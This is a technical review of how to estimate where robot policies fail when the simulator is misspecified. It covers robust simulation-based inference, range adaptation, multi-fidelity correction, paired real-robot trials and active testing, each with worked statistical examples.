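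In the simplest model, a simulation draws 100 numbers from a Gaussian with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, then reports their sample mean and standard deviation. The distortion adds noise to the 100 numbers. At the second strength, their standard deviation is about 2.24, whereas nearly all the training values lie within 0.15 of 1, so the networks have to extrapolate far beyond their training data. All three methods were accurate on undistorted data, but at this strength NPE and NLE gave posteriors that didn't overlap. Accuracy fell whichever random seed was used for training, but the form of the error was unpredictable, so nobody could have corrected for it in advance.

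Every method did better with the 100 raw numbers than with the two summaries. Cannon and colleagues are unsure why, but they suspect the cause is the sample standard deviation, which the distortion changes and which contains no information about the mean in this model. If they are right, a robot engineer who feeds a network every available measurement could get a bad estimate because the simulator gets one irrelevant quantity wrong.

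Rejection ABC was more robust in two of the three models. Cannon and colleagues kept the closest 1% of 100,000 simulations, and in the Gaussian model the resulting posteriors were conservative at every strength of distortion. This is probably because ABC returns only settings it has simulated and never extrapolates. No method worked well in the third model, a simulated financial market in which the distortion was a burst of volatility lasting 16 of 100 time steps. Averaging several networks usually helped, but not always enough. Cannon and colleagues left out sequential methods because these can compound an early mistake.

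Their benchmark tests whether a network reproduces the posterior that the faulty simulator implies. A network that did this perfectly would still be overconfident in the Gaussian example. The 90% region of that posterior is the sample mean plus or minus 0.16, because the simulator uses a standard deviation of 1. At the second strength of distortion, that region contains the true mean only 54% of the time.

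### Allowing for an error in advance

Ward and colleagues responded with a robust version of NPE that makes room for a mismatch between simulated and real data. It works in four steps:

1. Train an NPE network on simulations, and fit a second density to the simulated summary numbers.
2. Assume that each real summary is either a nearly exact copy of a simulated one or a distorted copy, with equal odds. The error in a distorted copy is typically about a quarter of a standard deviation but can be far larger.
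3. Use MCMC to draw values that the summaries might have had without distortion.
4. Give each draw to the NPE network and pool the posteriors.

If y is the real observation and x its undistorted version, the result is

p(θ|y) = ∫ p(θ|x) p(x|y) dx.

The third step also estimates the probability that each summary is distorted, which can point the engineer to the fault in the simulator.

They tested the method on four tasks, with 50,000 simulations and 1,000 distorted observations each. For comparison, they trained an ordinary NPE network on simulations with the same kind of error already added. The table gives the average squared error of the posterior mean, on a scale where ignoring the data and always guessing the prior mean scores about 1:

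| Unknown | Ordinary NPE | NPE trained on noisy simulations | Robust NPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a Gaussian | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Ten means, averaged | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Epidemic: infection rate | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Epidemic: recovery rate | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Tumour: number of cells | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Tumour: number of clusters | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Tumour: cancer cells per cluster | 1.92 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

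In the epidemic task, Ward and colleagues moved only 5% of weekend cases to the following Monday, as a reporting delay might, and ordinary NPE then estimated the infection rate worse than a guess from the prior would. In a worked example, the robust method correctly identified the faulty summary statistic, which was the similarity between one day's cases and the next. Adding noise to the training simulations gave most of the benefit of the robust method with much less work. Both remedies still did worse than guessing in the last row of the table. When the simulator was correct, the robust method's posteriors were slightly too wide.

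### Learning the error from real data

Ward and colleagues set the likely size of the error beforehand. O'Callaghan and colleagues estimate it from real observations, without needing to know their true parameters. They first train an NLE network on 100,000 simulations. They then train two more networks together, one for the noise that would make simulated data resemble the real data and one for the posterior. With a single real observation, the method was overconfident on every task where they varied the number of observations. Ten observations were enough for the tumour and epidemic tasks.

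Their pendulum task is the most similar to the shifted friction boundary. The simulator records a swinging pendulum every 0.05 seconds. The real instrument has a faulty clock and records every 0.075 seconds, so each pendulum seems to swing 1.5 times as fast as it does. A real recording of a pendulum with frequency 1 is identical to a simulated recording of one with frequency 1.5, so nothing about it looks wrong. If the true frequencies are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, only the fastest third of pendulums produce recordings that the simulator never would.

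A method therefore needs many recordings to detect the fault. O'Callaghan and colleagues report good calibration with about 100 or more, while NPE trained on noisy simulations did badly. But their correction can only add noise, so it can widen the posterior enough to include the true frequency but can't divide the frequency by 1.5. They say that if all the real data look like simulated data, the engineer will most likely need a set of real observations with known parameters.

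*Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called RoPE. It uses a small set of real observations with known parameters to adjust the network that summarises each observation, so that a real observation and simulations with the same parameters get similar summaries. RoPE then pairs a batch of real observations with a batch of simulated ones by optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total distance between summaries. The posterior for a real observation is a weighted average of the posteriors for the simulated observations matched to it.

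One setting controls how many simulations each real observation is matched with. At one extreme, every real observation is matched equally with every simulation, and the posterior returns to the prior. The user can therefore give up precision for caution. Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on simulated problems and on two physical devices, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel, and report reliable uncertainty estimates from a small amount of labelled data. They also warn that any such correction creates a new posterior, so the user has to choose how cautious it should be.

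### Stretching the parameter range

A simulator with good physics can still mislead if the engineer searches the wrong range of settings. Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Heuristic Adaptation of Potentially Misspecified Domain Support for Likelihood-Free Inference*, study cases where the true value lies outside the range. The posterior then concentrates at the nearest edge, often in a narrow peak that can be mistaken for a confident estimate. They treat this concentration as a warning and extend the range.

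They run BayesSim in rounds, drawing each batch of settings from the mixture of Gaussians fitted in the round before. After each round, one of three rules can change the range:

- EDGE adds up the posterior probability in a narrow zone next to each edge. If the total exceeds a threshold, the edge moves outwards by 20% of the range.
- MODE compares the centres of the Gaussians with their positions in the previous round, and stretches the range if enough of them are near an edge and moving towards it.
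- CENTRE keeps the width of the range and moves its midpoint to the average of the Gaussian centres.

The engineer also sets outer limits, beyond which the simulator would break down.

Kamaras and colleagues first tried the rules on a predator–prey model and a queueing model, with 100 simulations per round. In the predator–prey model, they chose ranges that excluded the true values of two of the four rates. The estimates of the other two rates also got worse, although their ranges were correct. Starting with a very wide range was a poor remedy because many extreme settings made the simulation fail and used up the budget. EDGE was the most reliable rule overall. MODE was hard to tune and did almost as badly as no adaptation on the predator–prey model, but it gave the best parameter estimates for the queue.

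EDGE stretches the range when the data are uninformative, as well as when the posterior piles up at an edge. In the predator–prey tests, its threshold was 0.5% of the probability in an edge zone. If each zone covers a tenth of the range, a flat posterior has 10% in each, twenty times the threshold. Even a bell curve in the middle of the range would trigger the rule if its standard deviation exceeded about 16% of the range. Kamaras and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain early rounds can cause unnecessary changes.

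They then used EDGE with a real robot arm. The arm holds a strip of silicone by one end and must whip the top cube off a stack of six without disturbing the others. The unknowns are the strip's length and stiffness, and the original range allowed lengths from 195 to 305 millimetres. The trials had three stages:

1. A policy trained across the original range made one real run with each of four strips.
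2. From each recording, BayesSim inferred the length and stiffness in 15 rounds of 100 simulated runs, once with EDGE and once without.
3. For each of the eight posteriors, Kamaras and colleagues trained a new policy on 12 simulated strips drawn from it.

They ran each of these eight policies and two reference policies four times with every strip, for 160 real runs. They report that adaptation improved performance for three of the four strips. For the fourth, which was short and very soft, the original range was already suitable, and the adapted policy performed worse and less consistently.

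The evidence for an improvement is weak, because each policy had only four runs per strip. If two equally good policies have four successes between them in eight runs, the new one gets three or more 24% of the time. The scoring was also unreliable. In one set of four runs with the longest strip, the camera system gave two runs full marks, but the video showed useful behaviour in only one. The policy adapted for that strip also worked better with a slightly shorter one.

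The four strips were 200 to 290 millimetres long, which is inside the original range, but EDGE still stretched the length range downwards for one of the short strips and upwards for the longest. A pile-up at the edge can therefore mean that the simulator must be given a false length to imitate the real strip. Kamaras and colleagues note that the settings that best match an object's behaviour may differ from its physical properties. Stretching the range may then improve the imitation and the policy but hide a fault in the simulator's physics. An engineer who measured real strips and put those lengths into the simulator would get the wrong failure map.

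### What carries over to a yes-or-no outcome

These methods depend on a visible sign that the simulator is wrong, such as a summary that the simulator never produces. A yes-or-no outcome rarely gives one, because the simulated policy fails often enough that a real failure never looks unusual. A cluster of failures at the edge of the range isn't a sign either, because failures naturally cluster at extreme conditions. In the friction example, they cluster near zero, the lowest possible value.

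Correcting the outcome doesn't repair the map. With only two outcomes, both the integral used by Ward and colleagues and RoPE's weighted average reduce to a blend of two simulated distributions:

w p(θ|F) + (1 − w) p(θ|S),

where S is success and w is the weight on simulated failures. In the friction example, both distributions are flat between 0.1 and 1, so no choice of w can put a step at 0.15. Suppose the correction uses the right real failure rate and changes as few outcomes as possible. Then w = 0.108/0.152 = 0.71, which gives these shares of the failures:

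| Friction | Simulator | After correction | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 83% | 60% | 59% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 1% | 2% | 30% |
| Above 0.15 | 16% | 38% | 11% |

The correction gets the first row right but puts the missing failures in the wrong place. They lie in a narrow strip next to the known failure region, but an engineer relying on the correction would look for a problem with ordinary objects.

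RoPE assumes that the real observation depends on the parameters only through its simulated counterpart. This is false here, because the simulated policy nearly always succeeds at frictions of both 0.12 and 0.5, while the real policy drops the object with friction 0.12 and holds the one with friction 0.5. The assumption would be more plausible if the observation were a detailed recording, such as the forces on the gripper, that distinguished the two objects in simulation.

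Detecting the error from real outcomes also takes many rollouts if their conditions are unknown. An engineer would need about 430 real rollouts to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the real failure rate is 15.2% and not 10.8%. If the engineer knows the friction, two rollouts at 0.12 may be enough, because two failures there have a probability of only 0.04% under the simulator. But the engineer has to choose a setting in the right strip.

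### Combining cheap and costly simulators

A more accurate simulator can correct the boundary because it gives new outcomes at known settings. It is usually slower, so multi-fidelity inference runs many fast simulations and a few accurate ones. In the neural version, the engineer trains a posterior network on the fast simulations and then continues training it on the accurate ones. If the two simulators behave similarly, the second stage needs far fewer examples than training from scratch would.

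The calculation is simpler for a failure rate. Run N cheap rollouts, then choose n further settings at random from the operating distribution and run each in both simulators. Write C for a cheap outcome and D for a costly one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ Cᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Dⱼ − Cⱼ).

The first term is the low-compute simulator's failure rate, and the second is the average correction. The simulator's errors cancel on average, however large they are.

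The reduction in slow rollouts depends on how often the two simulators disagree. Suppose the fast simulator puts the friction boundary at 0.1 and the slow one puts it correctly at 0.15. If both use the same random draws, they disagree only between those values, in 4.4% of rollouts. The difference between their outcomes, D − C, then has a variance of 0.044 × 0.956 = 0.042, compared with 0.152 × 0.848 = 0.129 for the slow simulator's outcome D alone. The engineer therefore needs only a third as many slow rollouts for the same precision, as long as fast rollouts are plentiful. With unrelated random draws, the reduction shrinks from two thirds to about a quarter, because chance failures in one simulator no longer match those in the other. Two simulators that disagree as completely as the pair in the ROBOGATE comparison would give no reduction.

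To map failures, the engineer can concentrate the slow simulator's rollouts near the failure boundary found with the fast one. Thirty rollouts spaced evenly between frictions of 0.05 and 0.20 would usually locate the true boundary to within 0.01. If they were spread from 0 to 1, only one or two would fall in the range where the simulators give different results. Some rollouts should still go elsewhere, in case the slow simulator has a failure region that the fast one lacks.

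The corrected map inherits every error in the slower simulator. If both simulators use the same simplified model of contact, they may agree almost everywhere and both mispredict when the object slips. A small correction is therefore no evidence that either simulator matches the real robot.

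## Trials on physical robots

Trials on a physical robot are the final check on a simulated failure estimate. These trials are slow, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most published success rates are based on only 20 to 40 of them. The RADIUM car trial, for example, used 20 runs per policy. Much of the recent work therefore uses a few real trials to check or correct a simulator.

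### Ranking policies

Yang and colleagues compared RoboLab with RoboArena, a network of laboratories where evaluators run two policies on a real robot without knowing which is which. RoboArena turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Four of the RoboLab policies had a rating, and both benchmarks ranked them in the same order, a Spearman (rank) correlation of 1.00. A random ordering of four policies would match 1 time in 24. The order also follows the release dates of the underlying models, from PaliGemma in July 2024 to π0.5 in April 2025, so ranking newer models higher would have matched RoboArena too.

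The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was 0.68. If the two measures were unrelated and normally distributed, four points would be equally likely to give any correlation from −1 to 1, so a correlation of 0.68 or more would occur 16% of the time. Yang and colleagues prefer the rank correlation because success rates and Elo ratings use different scales. They leave the comparison of individual tasks to future work.

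Other simulators match RoboArena more closely. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a simulated copy of a real room from a two-to-five-minute video. It uses Gaussian splatting, a reconstruction method, to render realistic images, and extracts a mesh from the same reconstruction to simulate the physics. The paper reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.9 with its own matched real trials and 0.98 with RoboArena. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with 752 RoboArena trials of picking up objects. The correlations for opening and closing tasks, which had fewer real trials, were also positive but had wider error bars.

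Jain and colleagues get their best agreement after briefly fine-tuning each policy on simulated demonstrations, to adapt it to the look of the simulated images. The demonstrations don't come from the test scenes or tasks. But fine-tuning changes the policy's weights, so a failure map made this way describes the fine-tuned policy, and an engineer who deploys the original would have to assume that both fail in the same places.

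Jain and colleagues also measure how badly a simulator misorders policies. For each policy, they find the largest real performance gap between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these gaps across policies. If three policies succeed 90%, 60% and 50% of the time on real robots and the simulator swaps the last two, the score is (0 + 10 + 10)/3, or 6.7 percentage points. They describe a simulator with a correlation near 1 and a misordering score near 0 as well calibrated. Halving every simulated success rate would change neither measure, which is also true of Kim's ranking score.

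A simulator can match the real robot's success rate and still be wrong about where the failures occur. Suppose the friction policy drops slippery objects in simulation, as before, but on the real robot it instead fails with the tenth of objects with the highest friction, perhaps because they stick to the fingers on release. The policy would fail in 10.8% of rollouts in both settings, but 83% of the simulated failures would occur at frictions below 0.1, compared with only 2% of the real ones.

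### Comparing one kind of condition at a time

In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing a failure map. They ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts, with three VLA models, seven tasks and five kinds of change to the scene's appearance or the required movement. The real rollouts took place in a laboratory that the models had not seen in training, and the simulation was an approximate copy of that laboratory. Real and simulated scores agreed well for each kind of change, with points near the line where the two are equal. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because a simulator that understated the effect of moving a camera would produce points off that line.

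The comparison is too coarse to check a failure map in detail. There are 105 combinations of model, task and change, so each had seven or eight pairs if the pairs were spread evenly. Agreement about camera shifts in general also doesn't show that the real and simulated robots start to fail at the same displacement. The simulated limit could be 5 centimetres for one task and 15 for another when both are really 10, and the average could still be correct.

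Sedlacek and colleagues score a robot's progress through a task instead of whether it succeeds. Putting an object in a container has five equally weighted stages: reaching it, grasping it, lifting it, moving it close to the container and getting it inside. Two robots with the same average score can have very different failure rates. An average of 0.8 could mean that every rollout failed at the last stage, or that 80% succeeded and the rest never reached the object.

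In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained only on real data put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but it succeeded in different ways in the two settings. Real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.96 across general manipulation tasks, but only 0.74 across all tasks. According to the paper, the policy can make up for differences between simulation and reality by trying again, but on precision tasks a first mistake does too much harm for a retry to help. A simulator may therefore be least reliable on tasks where small errors in physics decide the outcome.

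### Correcting the average with paired trials

If a simulator is wrong by a consistent amount, a few real trials can measure the error. Badithela and colleagues do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Their version, SureSim, works as follows:

1. Draw a large set of conditions from the operating distribution and rebuild each one in the simulator.
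2. Run the policy in all the simulated copies.
3. Choose n of the conditions at random and run the real robot in those as well.
4. Average the real-minus-simulated differences over the n pairs, and add the result to the simulated average.

Y is the score from a real trial, and f is the score from the matching simulation. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for combining a fast and a slow simulator, except that the real robot replaces the slow simulator, so the simulator's errors again cancel on average. It also adds a confidence interval that holds for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known limits.

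A poor simulator makes the interval wide. With plentiful simulation, the variance of the estimate is roughly the variance of Y − f divided by n, where Y is the real score, f is the simulated score, and n is the number of real trials. Real trials alone give the variance of Y divided by n, so pairing helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores are equally variable, their correlation must be above 0.5.

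Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One was a diffusion policy, which generates movements with a diffusion model. It had learned to pick up only a tomato. The other was π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. The researchers gave partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

| Test | Correlation | Average real score | Average simulated score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences |
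|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.932 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated objects, SureSim narrowed the 90% interval for the diffusion policy from 0.187 to 0.16. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so matching it with real trials alone would take about 82, where a trial is one object scored over five real runs. SureSim therefore needed 27% fewer real trials. For π0 with four starting positions, it needed just over 20% fewer.

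The variances in the table suggest a larger saving, up to 48% for the diffusion policy and 35% for π0. The shortfall is probably due to the guarantee. Scores lie between 0 and 1, but differences can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the interval has to allow for this wider range.

Simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed for the three easier positions. The policy nearly always succeeded there on the real robot, so the real scores varied little, and subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance. Simulation may therefore be less helpful for estimating the failure rates of better policies.

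The guarantee also requires the extra simulated conditions to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had 3D models of their 120 objects, but they took the extra objects from a public collection, after removing those with no counterpart in the real set. In simulation, π0 averaged 0.772 on the extra objects and 0.820 on the real set. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. If the extra objects are harder, the interval estimates performance on a slightly different task from the one the robot did. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable large set of matched real and simulated objects exists yet. They tested the coverage of their intervals using a second simulator in place of real trials.

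### Why correlations fall when conditions are compared singly

The correlations in this table are well below the 0.9 or more that other studies report for whole policies. Badithela and colleagues say that predicting a real outcome from one specific starting position is extremely difficult. Part of the gap would remain even with a perfect simulator, because chance affects each rollout.

Suppose a simulator reproduces the friction policy's failure map exactly, but real and simulated rollouts have independent random draws. The variance of a single outcome is 0.108 × 0.892 = 0.096. The two rollouts share only the variation in failure probability across conditions, which has a variance of 0.070, so their correlation is 0.070/0.096, or 0.72. Among objects with friction above 0.1, the correlation is zero because they all have the same failure probability.

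A low correlation across single trials is therefore weak evidence against a simulator, especially where a policy nearly always succeeds. Averaging many simulated rollouts for each real one raises the maximum correlation in the friction example from 0.72 to 0.85. Badithela and colleagues similarly ran 20 simulated rollouts from slightly different positions for every real starting position. Repeating the real trials would raise the maximum further but use up the hardware time the method is meant to save.

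### Correcting a whole failure map

Prediction-powered inference needs only one number from the paired trials, the average error of the simulator. A failure map needs the error at every setting,

b(θ) = p_real(F|θ) − p_sim(F|θ).

In the earlier example, the simulator puts the friction boundary at 0.1 when it is really at 0.15. The overall failure rate is 0.108 in simulation and 0.152 in reality, so adding the average error of 0.044 to the simulated rate corrects it exactly. But the error is 0.88 for frictions between 0.1 and 0.15, and zero everywhere else. If an engineer added 0.044 to the whole map, the failure probability in that strip would be 0.064 when it is really 0.9, and the probability for ordinary objects would be about three times the true value.

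To correct the strip, the engineer needs pairs inside it. With 60 pairs drawn from the operating distribution, the strip would get three on average, and none in 5% of studies. An engineer who doesn't know where the error is needs many more pairs. Dividing friction into ten equal bins leaves six pairs per bin, so the standard error of each bin's correction is √10, or 3.2, times that of the correction to the overall average. With three parameters and ten bins each, there are 1,000 bins, and at least 940 of them have no pairs, so the map there is still the simulator's uncorrected output.

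An engineer can reduce this burden by estimating something narrower, such as the probability that a rollout both involves a slippery object and fails. The same method works if the engineer multiplies each outcome by 1 for slippery objects and 0 for others. Dividing the resulting estimate by the corrected failure rate gives the share of failures that involve slippery objects. The engineer must choose the region, here slippery objects, before seeing the results, and only pairs inside it provide information about the simulator's error there.

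Another option is to assume that the error changes smoothly with θ and fit a Gaussian process to the differences. Each pair then helps estimate the error at nearby values of θ, but such a model tends to smooth away errors confined to a narrow strip. Badithela and colleagues suggest choosing real trials where the simulator seems least accurate, but leave this to future work.

### Choosing real trials by what they would teach

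Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, use no simulator and choose real trials adaptively. They fine-tuned π0 on three tasks with a UR5e arm: lifting a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a green block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table's height (three levels) and the camera's position (three places). They then ran one trial of every combination within the arm's reach, for 2,331 real trials at about a minute each. These trials produced a rare reference map of a learned policy's performance on hardware.

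Their method fits a statistical model to the trials so far, and the model predicts a score and an uncertainty for each untested combination. It starts with 30 random trials, then repeatedly picks the combination with the highest value of some measure of usefulness. One such measure, called BALD, is the expected information gain about the model itself:

gain(θ) = H[y|θ] − average over models of H[y|θ, model].

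Here y is the score, and the entropy H measures how unpredictable it is. The average runs over several fitted models that are all plausible given the data. Suppose all of them put the chance of failure at some setting at 50%. The outcome is as unpredictable as possible, but a trial there wouldn't favour one model over another, so the gain is zero. If instead half of the models put the chance at 5% and half at 95%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1, because a single trial would give strong evidence about which half is right. A rule that chose settings only by how unpredictable their outcomes are would rank the two equally.

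Liao and colleagues replayed the trial selection on the stored results, with a budget of 100 trials per task. Adaptive selection typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. It matched random testing's best log-likelihood, a score that also rewards well-calibrated uncertainty, with 50 to 65 fewer. Its results also varied less from run to run, which matters to an engineer who will run only one study. The best combination was BALD with an ensemble of neural networks.

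Some of the gain may come from the model rather than the choice of trials, because the random-testing baseline used a Gaussian process and the best adaptive version used an ensemble. The saving in working time could also be smaller than the saving in trials, because moving a camera or changing the table height between trials probably takes longer than moving a block.

The reference map has one trial per combination. Liao and colleagues justify this by saying that the policy behaved consistently when they repeated trials. But for a policy like the friction one, a condition that causes failure once in fifty tries would appear on the map as either safe or broken. Their accuracy measure also averages over the whole map, so it doesn't show how well the method locates the edge of a failure region.

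The failure map shows that object position affected π0's performance most, followed by camera position and then table height. This ranking applies to shifts of about 6 inches for the object, 2.5 feet for the camera and 1 inch for the table. When several conditions changed at once, their effects roughly added up. The policy did much worse on the lowest table than on the highest, although it had trained on equal numbers of demonstrations at both heights. Liao and colleagues also collected extra demonstrations at selected points and found that the worst-scoring points were not the best places to collect them, so a failure map is an incomplete guide to repairing a policy.

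### Inferring simulator settings from real recordings

Real trials can also improve the simulator before the failure study begins. Their data can be used to estimate a posterior over the simulator's settings, as in BayesSim. *Neural Posterior Domain Randomization* (Muratore, Gruner and colleagues, 2022) added repeated rounds of inference to this approach.

Yu and Liu call their more recent version Neural Fidelity Calibration. They argue that BayesSim assumes some choice of settings can reproduce the real recording, which fails when the simulator omits a real effect. So they write the next state of the real robot as

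s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t); ψ) + g(s(t), a(t)) + noise,

where a is the action, f is the simulator with physical settings ψ, and g is whatever error remains when the settings are right. For a wheeled robot called the Jackal, ψ contains 13 numbers, including masses, wheel damping and friction. The remaining error has 15 numbers for the robot's motion, plus a 128-by-128 grid of corrections to the terrain map that the robot builds from its own sensors.

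A network infers all of these simulator settings together using flow matching, which trains it to turn random noise step by step into a sample from the posterior. This training happens in advance, on a million simulated two-second recordings. On the real robot, a detector compares recent motion with normal motion. When the detector raises an alarm, the network infers new settings, and the policy trains briefly in simulators that use them.

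The hardware trials used the Jackal with the broken axle. On the three rough outdoor courses, each controller made 27 runs:

| Controller | Success on rough terrain |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70% |
| Physical settings only, without the remaining error | 52% |
| BayesSim's network in place of flow matching | 48% |
| Single best-fit settings | 44% |
| Trained on real data without inference | 26% |

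The difference between the first and last rows is convincing, since two equally good controllers would produce a gap this large in favour of the first less than once in 500 experiments. The evidence that modelling the remaining error helps is weaker, because a gap at least as large as 19 successes to 14 would occur 13% of the time if it made no difference. Every controller completed all of its runs on flat laboratory floors, although some moved much less smoothly than others.

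These trials show that the posterior is useful for training, but they do not establish that it is calibrated. In simulation, where the true settings were known, the method assigned a higher density to those settings than the other methods did, for all five robots on both flat and rough ground.

Two features of the method would also cause trouble in a failure study. First, a second network can pull the sampled settings towards their average, because extreme settings slow training. A failure study needs those extremes, since the robot may fail there. Second, later rounds draw simulations from the previous posterior and don't correct for this. The result is an ordinary Bayesian update if the new network is given a fresh recording made under the same conditions, but reusing the old recording counts the same evidence twice. With a flat prior and a Gaussian posterior, the reported standard deviation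 would then be 29% too small.

### Averaging the failure map over uncertain settings

A posterior over simulator settings can be carried into the failure map. Let θ stand for the conditions that change from rollout to rollout, such as an object's friction, and ψ for facts about the robot that stay fixed but are uncertain, such as the strength of its gripper. Let D be the real recordings. By the rules of probability,

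p(F|θ, D) = ∫ p(F|θ, ψ, D) p(ψ|θ, D) dψ.

Two assumptions simplify this. Once θ and ψ are known, the old recordings say nothing more about the outcome, so the first factor is p(F|θ, ψ), the failure map in a simulator with settings ψ. And the next object's friction says nothing about the gripper, so the second factor is p(ψ|D), the posterior from the recordings. The result is

p(F|θ, D) = ∫ p(F|θ, ψ) p(ψ|D) dψ.

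The engineer draws a new setting ψ from the posterior for each simulated rollout and fits the map as usual. This takes no more rollouts than using a single best-fit setting.

Suppose the recordings leave it equally likely that the gripper is strong, with the friction boundary at 0.1, or weak, with the boundary at 0.15:

| Friction | Failure probability, strong gripper | Failure probability, weak gripper | Averaged map | Share of failures |
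|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 18% |
| Above 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 13% |

A study that used only the strong gripper would put 1% of failures in the middle row. The last column comes from applying Bayes' rule to the averaged map. Averaging the two failure distributions directly would give slightly different shares, because the weak gripper fails more often and accounts for more than half of the expected failures.

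The 0.46 in the middle row is an average over two possible grippers, one that would drop nearly all of these objects and one that would drop hardly any. Two rollouts in that row would both fail 41% of the time, rather than the 21% expected if they were independent, because they use the same gripper. An engineer should therefore keep ψ as an extra input when fitting the map and average over it only at the end. The separate maps for each value of ψ then show where a real trial would be most useful. One failure at a friction of 0.12 would raise the probability of a weak gripper from 50% to 98%.

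Yu and Liu do part of this calculation. They train the policy to maximise its expected reward averaged over the posterior. If the reward were 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, that average would be the failure rate under uncertain settings. But they use the average for training and don't compute a failure map. None of the other hardware studies above averages a failure map over simulator settings either. Sedlacek and colleagues fit 14 joint settings to three real recordings and keep a single setting for each. Badithela and colleagues adjust the simulated lighting until the policy performs as well as possible, which could hide failures that depend on lighting.

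### Starting from real failures

Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025), in *Fail2Progress*, start with a failure on the real robot and generate simulations that resemble it. Their robot plans with a learned model that predicts the result of each skill, such as whether a push will leave one object touching another. A failure occurs when the result differs from the prediction. The method then takes these steps:

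1. Rebuild the scene in the simulator and repeat the same action. If the simulated result matches the real one, the model's prediction was at fault. Otherwise, the simulator is.
2. If the prediction was at fault, generate 20 simulated scenes in which the objects have the same relations to each other as before the failure, such as being inside the same box.
3. For each scene, choose an action whose result the model finds hard to predict.
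4. Run the 20 simulations and retrain the model on them.

The second and third steps use Stein variational inference, which moves a group of samples towards probable scenes or informative actions while pushing the samples apart to keep the 20 simulations varied.

In simulated tests of tidying a table, with 300 trials per method, retraining on selected examples raised the success rate from 11% to 86%. Adding 2,000 ordinary training examples instead raised it to only 16%, so the choice of examples mattered far more than their number. On the real robot, the retrained model succeeded about 80% of the time, with 10 trials for each number of objects.

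The 20 scenes resemble a scene that led to a failure, but they are not samples from the failure distribution, because the method doesn't require the robot to fail in them and favours actions whose outcome is uncertain. Only the objects' positions vary, while friction and other physical properties keep preset values. Huang and colleagues also exclude failures caused by the simulator, which are the failures that would reveal errors in a simulated failure map.

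Their first step could also be used to test such a map. An engineer could collect real failures, record the conditions, and replay each one many times in the simulator. For the friction policy, the simulator predicts that 83% of failures involve objects that the policy usually drops in simulation. If the real boundary is at 0.15, only 59% of real failures will involve such objects. About 23 real failures would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Collecting them would take roughly 150 real rollouts, compared with about 430 to detect the error from the failure rate alone. Most of the failures that the simulator can't reproduce would have frictions between 0.1 and 0.15, which would show the engineer where the map is wrong.
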